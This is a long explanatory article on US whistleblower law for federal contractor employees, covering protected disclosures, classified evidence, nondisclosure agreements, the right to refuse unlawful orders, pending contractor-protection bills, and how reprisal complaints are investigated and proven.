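Section 2302 protects civil servants who disclose wrongdoing to anyone, including a reporter, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was about to remove marshals from overnight flights, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favor in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Sections 4701 and 4712 would not have protected a contractor employee who did the same.

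### Two reports about the same parachutes

Suppose a company makes parachutes for the Army and does no intelligence work. A technician there finds that the company has certified that 400 parachutes passed a strength test nobody ran. She emails the company's quality director, who investigates defects, and copies the Army official who oversees the contract. She gives the batch numbers, attaches the empty test log and writes that she thinks the certificates are false. The company fires her the next week.

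Section 4701 protects her report. A false certificate on a defense contract is a violation of law related to that contract, and untested parachutes are a specific danger to the people who will jump with them. The empty log made her belief reasonable, even if a second log later turned up in another office. Both people she wrote to are permitted recipients.

A colleague finds the same empty log and gives it to a reporter at a defense magazine. The company fires him too. His information is the same and his belief is just as reasonable, but section 4701 does not protect him because reporters are not among the recipients it lists. If the Army's investigators read the article and question him, what he tells them is protected, but the company can still argue that it fired him for talking to the magazine.

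### When the evidence is classified

Being on the list does not entitle a recipient to classified information. Section 4712, as reprinted by PolicyRisk, provides that it gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other law allows. Section 4701 has no such clause, but criminal secrecy laws still apply. Section 3234(c) protects only a "lawful disclosure", so it does not protect a report that breaks the secrecy rules.

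The recipient of a classified report must have a clearance at the right level and a need to know. Members of Congress have access because of their office, but their staff need clearances. An Army contracting officer may hold a top secret clearance and still have no access to the restricted program a worker wants to report on.

How a report is sent also matters. An engineer with secret test data that proves fraud can write to an inspector general over an ordinary connection, say in general terms that she has classified evidence of fraud, and ask for a secure meeting. If she sent the data itself over that connection, she would commit a security violation even though the inspector general is a proper recipient, and her employer could punish her for it.

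Officials sometimes mark documents secret to hide embarrassing facts. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade this, but a worker who suspects a violation still has to treat the document as classified until someone with authority releases it. Giving national defense information to a person not entitled to it is a crime under the Espionage Act, and courts have not let defendants argue that they acted in the public interest.

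### What nondisclosure agreements can forbid

Nearly everyone who does classified work signs at least one nondisclosure agreement with the government. The usual ones are Standard Form 312, for classified information in general, and Form 4414, for intelligence that needs special handling. Companies add their own agreements to protect trade secrets and customer data.

These agreements can lawfully stop a worker from giving classified information to anyone without authority to see it. They can also stop a worker from giving confidential business information to a competitor or, in most cases, to the press. They cannot waive the protections of sections 4701 and 4712, because both sections bar waiver by any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment. A company that fires someone for reporting fraud to an inspector general therefore cannot use a signed nondisclosure agreement as a defense.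 Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Congress's annual spending laws also bar agencies from spending money to enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it contains a set statement that the signer's existing rights still apply, including the right to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general. The rule is looser for people who work on intelligence activities but are not government employees, such as the staff of intelligence contractors, because agencies may adapt the wording of their agreements to the activity. In earlier years' versions of the law, the adapted agreement still had to make clear that it did not bar reports to Congress or authorized officials, but this covered only reports essential to exposing a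 "substantial violation of law", a narrow phrase that Congress removed from the defense contractor statute in 2008.

Agencies do not always include the required whistleblower statement in their nondisclosure agreements. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that the NSA could not produce a list of the agreements it had written, so the inspectors searched and found five. Four did not mention whistleblower protection, and the fifth had outdated wording. The electronic forms that people accept before entering restricted programs also lacked the statement, though Forms 312 and 4414 had it. The NSA agreed to correct its forms. The inspectors did not examine agreements written only for people outside the agency's workforce, so the evaluation does not show how many contractor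 employees have signed a defective one.

### The 2026 dispute over wider use

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment policy for the civil service, proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement that any agency could require its employees to sign. Most existing government agreements protect classified information, but this one would cover "Confidential Government Information", which OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) defines to include nonpublic material on internal operations, personnel matters, procurement and pending decisions. OPM cited recent leaks, including advance word of a US raid on Venezuela and the names of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. Its director, Scott Kupor, compared the agreement to those that private companies use, and OPM said employees would keep all their whistleblower rights.

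OPM's proposed governmentwide NDA for federal employees drew more than 30,000 comments, according to *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026). A coalition that included Protect Democracy (2026) opposed the plan, and the National Whistleblower Center argued in *NWC Opposes OPM's Proposed NDA for Federal Employees* (2026) that it would violate the First Amendment and the law protecting civil servants who report wrongdoing. The penalties in the draft include dismissal, a bar on future federal work and criminal charges, according to FedManager's *OPM Proposes Governmentwide NDA as Part of Crackdown on Federal Leaks*. OPM had not decided what should happen to people who refuse to sign, and asked the public for suggestions.

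OPM is right that the draft would not repeal any whistleblower law, but the critics' better argument is that employees who sign it could misunderstand their rights. The notice gives Congress, inspectors general and "other designated individuals" as examples of lawful recipients, but omits the right MacLean won to take unclassified evidence to a reporter. An employee with proof of waste in an unpublished procurement plan could easily conclude that the agreement forbids disclosing it outside those channels.

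In August the administration was still considering the plan, which members of both parties had criticized (Government Executive, 2026). In September, Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if their agencies disciplined them for breaking such an agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

The proposal covers federal employees, so a contractor's staff would not have to sign. If an agency wrote similar terms into its contracts, the ban on waivers in sections 4701 and 4712 would still protect reports to the seven kinds of recipient. Section 3234 has no such ban, so intelligence contractors' staff would have to rely on the required statement in the agreement.

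## Refusing an unlawful order

Suppose instead that a manager at the parachute company orders the technician to sign the certificate for the 400 untested parachutes. She refuses and tells nobody else, and the company fires her for insubordination. Signing would probably have been a crime, because federal law punishes knowingly false statements to the government. Section 4701 still gives her no claim, because she reported nothing.

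### What the current statutes leave out

Sections 4701 and 4712 forbid employers from punishing an employee for "disclosing" information to a permitted recipient. Taking part in legal proceedings about misconduct on a contract also counts as a disclosure, but refusing to carry out an order does not.

Section 3234(c) has the same limit. It protects a "lawful disclosure", and even its clauses on grievances, testimony and cooperation with an inspector general cover only what the worker discloses in the process. Section 3341(j), which bans retaliation through security clearances, is limited in the same way.

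As a result, a worker who reports an illegal order and then carries it out has more protection from dismissal than one who refuses it and stays silent. But carrying out the order may itself be illegal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally conduct electronic surveillance under color of law without legal authorization. An analyst ordered to do so may face prosecution if she obeys and lose her job if she refuses.

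### Reporting first and refusing afterward

For now, the safest course is to report the order before refusing it. The technician could email the quality director and the Defense Department's inspector general, explain that her manager wants her to certify tests nobody ran, and ask the company to withdraw the order. Those emails are protected disclosures. If the company fires her the next day, she can argue that it fired her because of them.

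The company will answer that it fired her for refusing to sign. Under section 4701 it then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her even if she had never sent the emails. A company that fires everyone who disobeys a direct order may be able to prove that, and firing her would then be lawful, at least under this statute. Her case improves if the company reassigned, rather than fired, other people who refused similar orders, or if the manager gave her the order only after she had complained.

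A refusal can sometimes also be a report. If the technician tells the quality director "I won't sign this, because nobody ran the tests", she has given evidence of a violation to a permitted recipient. The company would find it hard to separate its anger at the refusal from its anger at her reason. She might not be protected if she said the same words to a shift leader who isn't responsible for handling misconduct.

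She can also gain time without refusing by asking for the order in writing, for the rule that permits it, or for another task. These requests give the company less excuse to call her insubordinate. Jefferson, the cybersecurity manager at the Air Force simulation center, asked for written confirmation.

A few laws outside the whistleblower statutes protect refusal itself:

- Labor Department rules let most private employees refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and cannot wait for an inspection. They must ask the employer to remove the danger first, if they can. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), but they cover physical danger at work and not illegality.
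- The False Claims Act's retaliation clause covers "efforts to stop" fraud, and refusing to sign a false invoice is arguably one.
- Many states allow a suit by someone fired for refusing to commit a crime. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court recognized such a claim by a deckhand who refused to pump a boat's bilges into the water, but only for workers who can prove that the refusal was the sole reason for the dismissal.

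Virginia, home to many intelligence contractors, has gone further since 2020. Its statute protects employees who refuse an order to break any federal or state law or regulation, if they tell the employer that this is why. A worker on a secret program may still have trouble using it. State laws often do not apply on land, including some military bases, that the state ceded to the federal government before passing them. The government can also ask a court to keep secret evidence out of the case, which may leave the worker unable to prove what the order was.

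### The civil servants' right

In 1989, Congress gave civil servants a right to refuse unlawful orders. The clause, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), originally covered an order that would require the employee "to violate a law". Whether "a law" included regulations mattered a great deal, because regulations contain most of the detailed rules that officials work under.

Timothy Rainey, a State Department officer who oversaw a contract, said his supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he believed the procurement regulations forbade such interference, and he then lost his role overseeing the contract. In *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2016), the Federal Circuit held that the right to refuse an order that would violate a "law" covered only statutes, not regulations. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in the case of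 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, which had read "law" just as narrowly in another clause of section 2302. That reading had helped MacLean by stopping his agency from using its own regulation against him, but it left Rainey without protection.

Congress reversed the result in June 2017 with the Follow the Rules Act, which added the words "rule, or regulation". A civil servant can now refuse an unlawful order without first reporting it or asking the employer to change it. But the clause covers only orders that "would require" a violation, and it does not mention reasonable belief.

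The right to refuse an unlawful order extends to much classified work. A civilian Air Force engineer working on a classified weapon has it, because section 2302 covers the Air Force. Civil servants at the CIA and the NSA do not, because section 2302 excludes those agencies and section 3234 protects only their disclosures.

### Nuclear contractors

Workers at the Energy Department's nuclear sites have had refusal rights for decades. These rights come from a statute and a regulation, which set different conditions.

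| | Civil servants: 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D) | Nuclear workers: 42 U.S.C. 5851 | Energy Department contractors: 10 C.F.R. part 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a worker may refuse | An order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation | A practice that the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act makes unlawful | An activity that the worker believes would break a federal health or safety law, or that causes a reasonable fear of serious injury |
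| Before refusing | No condition | Tell the employer what is illegal | Ask the employer to fix the problem, and meet with a refusal |
| After refusing | No condition | No condition | Report the problem and the reasons for refusing within 30 days |
| Where to complain | Office of Special Counsel | Labor Department, within 180 days | Energy Department, within 90 days |

The Labor Department recognized a right to refuse before Congress added an explicit refusal clause to the nuclear statute in 1992. In *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984), the Secretary of Labor ruled that a worker could refuse a task if they reasonably and in good faith believed it was unsafe. The protection ended once responsible officials had investigated, found the task safe and adequately explained their finding to the worker.

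Neither set of rules would help with most unlawful orders outside nuclear work. For example, they would not protect a guard at a weapons laboratory who refuses to search employees' private messages illegally, because the search would not breach nuclear or safety law. Section 5851 also excludes contractors in the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which builds and maintains submarine reactors under heavy secrecy.

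#### How the rules worked at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons and is now being cleaned up. In 1997 a crew of pipe fitters there refused to install a valve rated for less pressure than the planned test would put on it, and their employer, Fluor Federal Services, laid them off. A jury later awarded eleven pipe fitters about $4.8 million, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld the award in 2008 in *Brundridge v. Fluor Federal Services*. The workers had sued under the state's wrongful dismissal law rather than either federal nuclear rule.

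Walter Tamosaitis used the federal statute after reporting a danger, not after refusing an order. He was a senior engineer at URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel on the plant meant to turn Hanford's radioactive tank waste into glass. He believed the plant's mixing system might let solids settle in the tanks and flammable gas build up. In the summer of 2010, while Bechtel was trying to declare the mixing problem solved by a deadline tied to its fee, he brought a list of about 50 unresolved concerns to a meeting. Within days, after a Bechtel manager emailed that "Walt is killing us", URS removed him from the project, then gave him a basement office and little to do.

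Tamosaitis filed a complaint with the Labor Department that July. The department reached no final decision within a year, so he went to federal court, as section 5851 allows. The trial judge ruled for URS, but in 2014 the Ninth Circuit revived the case and held that he was entitled to a jury. By then URS had laid him off. The company's new owner, AECOM, settled for $4.1 million in August 2015, five years after his removal.

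The settlement was large, but it depended on his persistence and his right to move his case from a slow agency to court. Few of his colleagues could have counted on the same outcome, and those watching had seen what happened to a senior engineer who raised concerns.

*Department of Energy: Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Energy Department had issued only two violation notices against contractors for unlawful retaliation in about 20 years. In 2013 the department decided that it lacked authority to enforce a key part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before. The auditors also found that the department's methods for judging whether workers felt free to speak were too flawed to support a conclusion, partly because contractors could assess themselves.

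Sandra Black ran the employee concerns program at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. She lost her job in 2015 and said the site's contractor had fired her for talking to these auditors.

Enforcement seems to be a bigger problem than the conditions in the nuclear rules. The pipe fitters and Tamosaitis had all told their employers what was wrong, but the department was unwilling to penalize a contractor it depended on. The same could happen at any agency that relies on a single company for important work.

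### The three bills

In S. 874, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, Senators Gary Peters and Chuck Grassley proposed giving contractor employees the right to refuse unlawful orders. The Senate's homeland security committee replaced the bill's entire text when it reported the bill in December 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate passed the new text without objection on April 29, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

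Three weeks later, on May 21, the Senate passed almost the same bill again as S. 4631. The copy of the May text at congress.wiki (2026) suggests that the Senate was correcting a paragraph number in section 4701, which is the only substantive difference between the bills apart from the year in the title. The April bill replaced paragraph 7 with a new ban on waiving whistleblower rights, and the May bill replaced paragraph 8. If the later number is right, the April bill would have deleted the wrong paragraph and left the old ban in place alongside the new one.

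The House had its own bill, H.R. 5578, from Representatives Robert Garcia and James Comer. The House oversight committee approved it 44 to 0 in December 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). The full House passed it by voice vote on July 20, 2026.

| | S. 874 and S. 4631 | H.R. 5578 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | New | New, in the same words |
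| Intelligence exclusion | Repeals it in sections 4701 and 4712 | Leaves it in both sections |
| Officials' requests for reprisal | Puts them beyond any official's authority and lets the agency head propose discipline | The same |
| Arbitration | Prevents an agreement signed before the dispute from taking away the right to go to court | The same |
| Section 3234(c) | No change | No change |

Under current law, an official's request for a reprisal can be lawful if it is a nondiscretionary directive within the official's authority. All three bills would remove that exception. A company could no longer defend a dismissal by pointing to an official's order, and the official would risk discipline. The worker still could not claim damages from the official or the agency, so the company would pay for a reprisal that its main customer may have pressured it to carry out.

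The bills' arbitration provision would add the worker's "forum" to the rights and remedies that current law protects. Many companies require new staff to agree to settle any dispute through a private arbitrator. The bills would let those workers go to court anyway.

The bills would also clarify who is covered. They would protect former employees who made their report, or refused the order, before they lost the job. They would replace the awkward phrase about employees of personal services contractors with "a person performing personal services". They would also protect contractors and subcontractors themselves, which would probably cover a self-employed consultant.

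#### What happens to intelligence contractors

Only the Senate bill ends the exemption for intelligence contractors. The House text in the Congressional Record (2026) keeps the exemption in both sections. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* correctly reports that the House bill does not cover these contractors, but the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) incorrectly says that both bills end the exemption.

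The House's wording may nevertheless protect some of them by accident. For a contractor's staff, the exclusion removes protection only from a "disclosure", and a refusal is not a disclosure. Read literally, the House bill would protect an NSA contractor's analyst who refused to carry out an illegal search, but section 4701 would not protect her if she reported it. Even explaining her refusal to a manager might count as a disclosure, so the company could claim it fired her for that. A court might well decide that Congress could not have meant such an odd result and read the exclusion to cover refusals too.

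The Senate's bill raises a different problem because its definition of a "protected individual" covers employees of contractors and grantees, "including" employees of an intelligence element. An intelligence element such as the NSA is a government agency and not ordinarily a contractor, so the added words either bring the agency's own civil servants under section 4701 or do very little. The broader reading is hard to apply because the section's remedies run mainly against contractors. The added words aren't needed to protect contractors' staff, since repealing the exclusion is enough to cover them.

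#### Where the legislation stands

The House took up the Senate's bill, S. 4631, on November 30, 2026, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Bureaucracy Times reports that the chair judged the ayes to have won the voice vote. Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin, who was managing the bill and supported it, then objected that too few members were present, a routine way to get a recorded vote. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed that vote among the House's business for December 1.

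The listing described the bill "as amended", so the House was no longer voting on the text the Senate had passed. The Senate would have to accept any amended version before it could go to the President. The obvious substitute is the text the House approved in July, which would keep the intelligence exclusion. The refusal clause is the same in both chambers' bills, so disagreement over the exclusion is the most likely obstacle. Until one version becomes law, sections 4701 and 4712 protect only disclosures.

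### How far the refusal clause would reach

The clause would protect someone who suffers a reprisal for refusing an order that "would require" them to break a law, rule or regulation "related to" a federal contract or grant. It would clearly cover the parachute technician, because her manager ordered her to sign a false certificate on an Army contract and she could not have obeyed without breaking the law. She would be protected even if she reported nothing.

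Her case is easy because everyone agrees on the facts and the law. An engineer who refuses an order she sincerely but wrongly believes to be illegal would have a harder case. The clause after the refusal clause protects disclosures of information that a person "reasonably believes" is evidence of misconduct, but the refusal clause has no such wording. When Congress includes a phrase in one clause and leaves it out of the next, courts usually infer that the omission was deliberate.

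California's main whistleblower law likewise applies a reasonable-belief standard to reports but not to refusals. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that an employee who claims that law's protection for refusing an order must show that obeying the order would actually have broken a law or rule. A federal court would not have to follow that decision, but it could easily apply the reasoning to the bills.

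Peters described his bill more generously. After the Senate passed S. 874, he said it would protect workers who refuse to do something "that they believe is illegal". Suhas Subramanyam, speaking in support of the House bill, referred only to refusing to participate in "illegal activity". Workers can also point to the *Pensyl* decision, in which the Labor Department accepted a reasonable belief as sufficient even though the nuclear statute then contained no refusal clause. Still, many judges now give a sponsor's remarks little weight against the text, and the stricter reading seems more likely to prevail.

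The words "would require" narrow the clause further. Suppose a manager tells a programmer to finish a database by Friday, and the only practical way is to skip a mandatory security review. The manager will say that the order required only a finished database. Or suppose a technician refuses to calibrate equipment for a test that others will conduct illegally. Calibration is lawful in itself, so the order may not require her to violate anything unless helping with the test is also illegal.

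The refusal clause is also unclear about what must relate to a contract. The disclosure clause requires the violation to relate to one, but the refusal clause can be read to require the law itself to. Procurement rules clearly relate to contracts, but a wiretapping statute may not, even if a contractor would be breaking it while doing contract work. A worker would argue that any law governing how the contract is performed is related to it. The civil servants' clause has no such limit, so it avoids the dispute.

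Some serious orders fall outside the clause under any reading. An engineer who reported a test that is likely to injure people but breaks no law would be protected under the danger category, but the bills would not protect her if she refused to run it. Part 708 would protect a nuclear contractor's engineer who refused, if she reasonably feared serious injury and followed its steps. The clause also may not cover orders that breach only a presidential directive. Much of the law on intelligence work comes from Executive Order 12333, which limits spying on Americans, and a court would have to decide whether an executive order is a "law, rule, or regulation".

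Workers would therefore still do well to report an order before refusing it, even if the bill becomes law. If the order turns out to be legal, the report is still protected as long as the worker's belief was reasonable, but the refusal might not be.

### Refusal in secret programs

Secrecy, the usual argument against letting intelligence workers take their complaints to more people, has much less force against refusal, because a person who declines to run a search discloses nothing. In March 2004, James Comey, then acting Attorney General, refused to certify that part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance program was lawful. President Bush renewed the program without his signature, then changed it after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The press did not reveal the program until December 2005. A contractor's analyst lacks Comey's leverage, because Comey was a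 senior official whose resignation would have embarrassed the President.

Refusal can also stop a violation sooner than a report can. An inspector general may need six months or more to investigate a report, while an unlawful search or a dangerous experiment can take only an afternoon. Workers who can only report may have to commit the violation while they wait for a ruling.

The best argument against protecting people who refuse orders is that those inside secret programs often cannot know whether an order is lawful. The government splits these programs into compartments, and an analyst may see an instruction without the court order or legal opinion behind it. Some refusals would therefore be mistakes, and a mistaken refusal during a military operation or a fast-moving investigation could get people killed. For this reason, the armed forces presume that orders are lawful. A soldier who disobeys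 takes the risk of being wrong, unless the order is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

Official approval can be mistaken too. From 2006, a secret court allowed the NSA to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on did not authorize the collection. Under that ruling, an analyst who refused to take part in 2010 would have been right about the law, but her managers could have shown her a judge's order authorizing the collection. Her three years to file a complaint under sections 4701 and 4712 would also have run out before the appeals court ruled.

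The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on what the right gives the worker. A ban on reprisals protects the worker's job but does not let the worker stop a program, because the agency can give the task to someone else. A mistaken refusal therefore does little harm if many people can do the work and a great deal if only one specialist can. Conditions like those in part 708 would reduce the risk, because managers would hear the objection first and could produce the legal authority or reassign the task. There may be no time for that exchange in an emergency, and Congress could reasonably set a stricter standard for emergencies.

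Experience gives some reason to think a refusal right is workable. Defense Department civil servants outside the intelligence agencies, including those on classified weapons programs, have had one since 1989, and Congress strengthened it in 2017. The exclusion of the naval reactor contractors is evidence against this, since Congress considered at least one secret program too sensitive for the nuclear statute. Neither example closely resembles a surveillance program, where the legality of an order is often classified.

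That last problem also affects which standard Congress should choose. If a worker must prove that the order was illegal, an investigator or judge has to examine the full legal basis for the program, which the government will want to keep secret. If a reasonable belief is enough, they mainly have to decide what the worker knew at the time and whether a sensible person would have drawn the same conclusion. The reasonable-belief standard is more generous to workers, but it would require the government to reveal less.

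## Proving a reprisal and having it investigated

A contractor employee who makes a protected disclosure and then loses their job has to show that the two are connected. Few employers admit to reprisal, so sections 4701 and 4712 provide for an official investigation and set rules of proof that favor the worker. Employees of intelligence contractors use a different process, which can end with a review by a panel of inspectors general from other agencies.

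### Filing the complaint

Under section 4701, a worker on a Defense Department contract files a reprisal complaint with that department's inspector general, usually through a hotline, and a worker on a NASA contract files with NASA's. Under section 4712, the complaint goes to the inspector general of the civilian agency involved. The original disclosure, by contrast, may go to any federal inspector general. For example, a shipyard welder can report faked inspections to the Navy's inspector general, but if the shipyard fires him for it, his reprisal complaint goes to the Defense Department's.

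A worker has three years from the date of a reprisal to file a complaint, and each reprisal probably has its own deadline. A worker demoted in March 2024 and dismissed in January 2026 would have until March 2027 to complain about the demotion and until January 2029 to complain about the dismissal. Waiting is still risky because the nuclear rules have much shorter deadlines, companies delete old email, and a dismissed worker usually loses access to the company's systems the same day.

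An inspector general must investigate unless one of three grounds for declining applies:

- The complaint is frivolous.
- It does not allege a violation of the section, for example because the worker reported the problem only to a newspaper.
- Another federal or state proceeding that the worker started has already addressed it.

The last ground can count against someone who first sues in state court over the same dismissal. It does not cover an inquiry that a colleague or the agency started, and a suit about something else should not trigger it. The contractor CSRA removed a worker named Ikome from a job with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and he sued the company for discrimination and lost. During that suit, he told the EPA's inspector general that CSRA had fired him for reporting misconduct. The inspector general asked for more time rather than turning him away, according to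 HRD's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor*.

The inspector general may not answer questions about the worker or release information from them without their consent, except when federal law requires the disclosure or when it is "necessary to conduct an investigation". Investigators can hardly ask a company why it fired someone without naming the person, and the company also receives the final report. In practice, confidentiality protects the worker from the press and future employers, but the old employer will nearly always learn who complained.

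The inspector general has 180 days to issue a report or decline the case, and can take up to 180 more if the worker agrees. The report goes to the worker, the company and the agency head, who must then grant or deny relief. Neither section penalizes an inspector general who is late. Ikome sued to make the EPA's inspector general finish an overdue report, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2026. Workers can instead sue the company once 210 days have passed without an order, or 30 days after an agreed extension ends.

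A worker who refuses the inspector general's request for an extension gets the case to court sooner, but agreeing may produce a favorable report to show the jury. Agreeing makes more sense for a worker with little money for lawyers, because the government pays for the investigation.

### Who has to prove what

Both statutes take their rules of proof from 5 U.S.C. 1221(e), part of the whistleblower law for civil servants. The same rules apply whether an inspector general, an agency head or a jury decides the case.

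The worker must first prove, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer took action against them, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in that action. In *Marano v. Department of Justice* (1993), the Federal Circuit read "contributing factor" to include anything that tends to affect the decision in any way, even alongside other causes. The standard in ordinary employment law is much stricter. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court required people who sue for retaliation under the main discrimination law to show that the employer would not have acted without their complaint.

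A worker can prove that a disclosure was a contributing factor in a reprisal by showing that the person who made the decision knew about the disclosure and acted soon enough afterward that a reasonable person could see a link. The worker doesn't need a hostile email or a confession. The Merit Systems Protection Board has accepted gaps of more than a year between the disclosure and the reprisal.

The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This means a firm belief, well above "more likely than not" but below the certainty needed for a criminal conviction. Showing that it had grounds to fire the worker is not enough. For example, an employer that could have fired someone for lateness, but had never fired anyone else for it, has not shown that it would have fired this worker anyway.

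Congress borrowed the proof rules from the civil servants' law, but not that law's list of forbidden acts. The civil servants' law bans threatening a personnel action or failing to take one, as well as taking one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. Sections 4701 and 4712 say that a worker may not be discharged, demoted, or "otherwise discriminated against", and those last words can cover lesser measures. In the case of Marseilles Jefferson, the cybersecurity manager at the Air Force simulation center, the company took away his permission to work from home before it fired him, according to Law.co. It is less certain whether the sections cover a threat that the employer never carries out.

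### A dismissal at a Navy laboratory

*Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC* (2026), a decision by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), shows how these rules work when both sides have evidence. The case concerns a technician who calibrated instruments for a contractor at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana.

| Date | Event |
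|---|---|
| March 2023 | A colleague complains that a Navy official at the laboratory got the contractor to hire his "buddy", and then that the official swore at him and told him to look for another job |
| May 4, 2023 | The technician testifies in the Navy's inquiry, describing the shouting and an unqualified hire whom the official had wanted |
| May 22 and 26 | The official tells investigators he would bet the accusation came from the technician or the colleague, and writes that the technician is assisting "the Disruption" |
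| July 2023 | Goldbelt takes over the contract and keeps the existing staff |
| July 26, 2023 | The official emails Goldbelt asking it to remove both men |
| July 27, 2023 | Goldbelt fires them |
| November 3, 2023 | The technician files a complaint with the Defense Department's hotline |
| March 19, 2026 | The inspector general issues the final report, upholding the complaint |

Goldbelt argued that the testimony was not a protected disclosure because it had nothing to do with the contract, and cited the Ninth Circuit's decision in the case of Sana Kappouta, the interpreter in Baghdad. The investigators replied that hiring someone with no calibration experience affected the value of the work the Navy was buying. The testimony about the hire was important because a complaint only about shouting would have looked much more like Kappouta's.

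The technician easily met the rest of his burden of proof. The official's own words showed that he suspected the technician, and he asked for the technician's removal 83 days after the testimony. The harder question was whether the official and the company would have acted anyway.

| Question | Evidence for the technician | Evidence against him |
|---|---|---|
| Were the stated reasons genuine? | The Navy employee who monitored the contract had heard no complaints about him from anyone but the official. A co-worker whom the official named as wanting to leave because of the technician denied saying so | The same co-worker called the technician's work "absolutely horrible". Work in his area had stopped during a 2022 audit because he was not wearing proper safety glasses |
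| Was there a motive? | The inquiry cost the official a post that his supervisor called his "dream job" | Goldbelt's managers probably did not know that the technician had testified |
| How did they treat others? | The official had asked Goldbelt to remove nobody except the two men he saw as whistleblowers | Goldbelt treated both men the same way |

The technician also admitted looking up new colleagues online and discussing what he found, and another witness called him unprofessional. If he had needed to prove that his testimony was the decisive cause, he might well have lost. But Goldbelt told investigators that no specific incident while he worked for the company had led to the dismissal, and that the official's email was the key factor. Its operations director had not been thinking of firing him. DoD OIG concluded that the evidence did not clearly and convincingly show that either the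 official or the company would have acted the same way if he had not testified.

#### The company that did not know

Goldbelt's best argument was that it could not have punished the technician for testimony it had never heard about. The investigators answered with the "cat's paw" theory, which makes an employer liable when a biased person causes the decision, even if the formal decision-maker is unbiased. The Supreme Court applied it to a hospital in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), where two supervisors had set out to get an employee fired. Goldbelt pointed out that the biased person in its case worked for the customer, and called applying the theory there a novel extension of the law.

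The objection has some force, because *Staub* relied on the rule that a company is responsible for the acts of its own agents, and a Navy official is not Goldbelt's agent. DoD OIG replied only that the theory does not require both people to work in the same organization. Section 4701 itself offers a stronger reply. It prohibits a reprisal even when a company carries it out at an official's request, so Congress evidently expected that the bad motive would sometimes be the customer's. If the customer's motive did not count, a company could escape liability by not asking about it.

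### When an official orders the removal

Goldbelt also relied on an exception in section 4701(a)(3)(B). Section 4712 has the same exception for officials of civilian agencies. It has three parts:

| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| A reprisal is "prohibited even if it is undertaken at the request of" an official | The company cannot excuse itself by saying that the customer wanted the worker gone |
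| "unless the request takes the form of a nondiscretionary directive" | The company has an excuse if the official left it no choice |
| "and is within the authority of" the official making the request | The excuse fails if the official had no power to give that order |

The company needs to meet both conditions. A suggestion does not count, even from the most senior official, and neither does an order from someone with no power over the contract.

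The investigators concluded that the official at Crane met neither condition. His email was a request, and Goldbelt's general counsel told them that he "wasn't telling us we had to do it". Under the contract, only the contracting officer, who signs and changes contracts for the government, could alter its terms. The contractor could not follow other officials' instructions that would alter them, except for orders the contracting officer had signed or the contract specifically authorized. Goldbelt argued that the email was a written directive from a government account, and that the contract let the government remove people over safety concerns. One of its managers said the email was basically directing the company to release the men.

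Much of the report covers the conflicting beliefs of Goldbelt's managers about the official's authority. Under the wording of the exception, those beliefs should matter little. The test is the form of the request and the official's actual authority, so a company is not excused if it honestly but wrongly thinks an order is binding.

Published rulings that apply the exception are hard to find. Goldbelt's attempt to use it failed, but a better-drafted order could succeed. Suppose the official had persuaded the contracting officer to send Goldbelt a signed order to remove the technician by Friday. Some contracts plainly allow such orders. For example, the government's standard workmanship clause for construction contracts lets the contracting officer require the removal of any employee the officer considers incompetent, careless or "otherwise objectionable". Goldbelt would have had to obey, and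 the removal might not have been a prohibited reprisal, even though the same official's anger had prompted it.

The technician would still have three arguments. The first is that no official has authority to give an order meant to punish a whistleblower. That is a natural reading of "authority", but it would leave the exception with almost no effect, since the exception applies only to reprisals. The bills before Congress would add an express rule on this point, which suggests that their sponsors did not trust the present wording.

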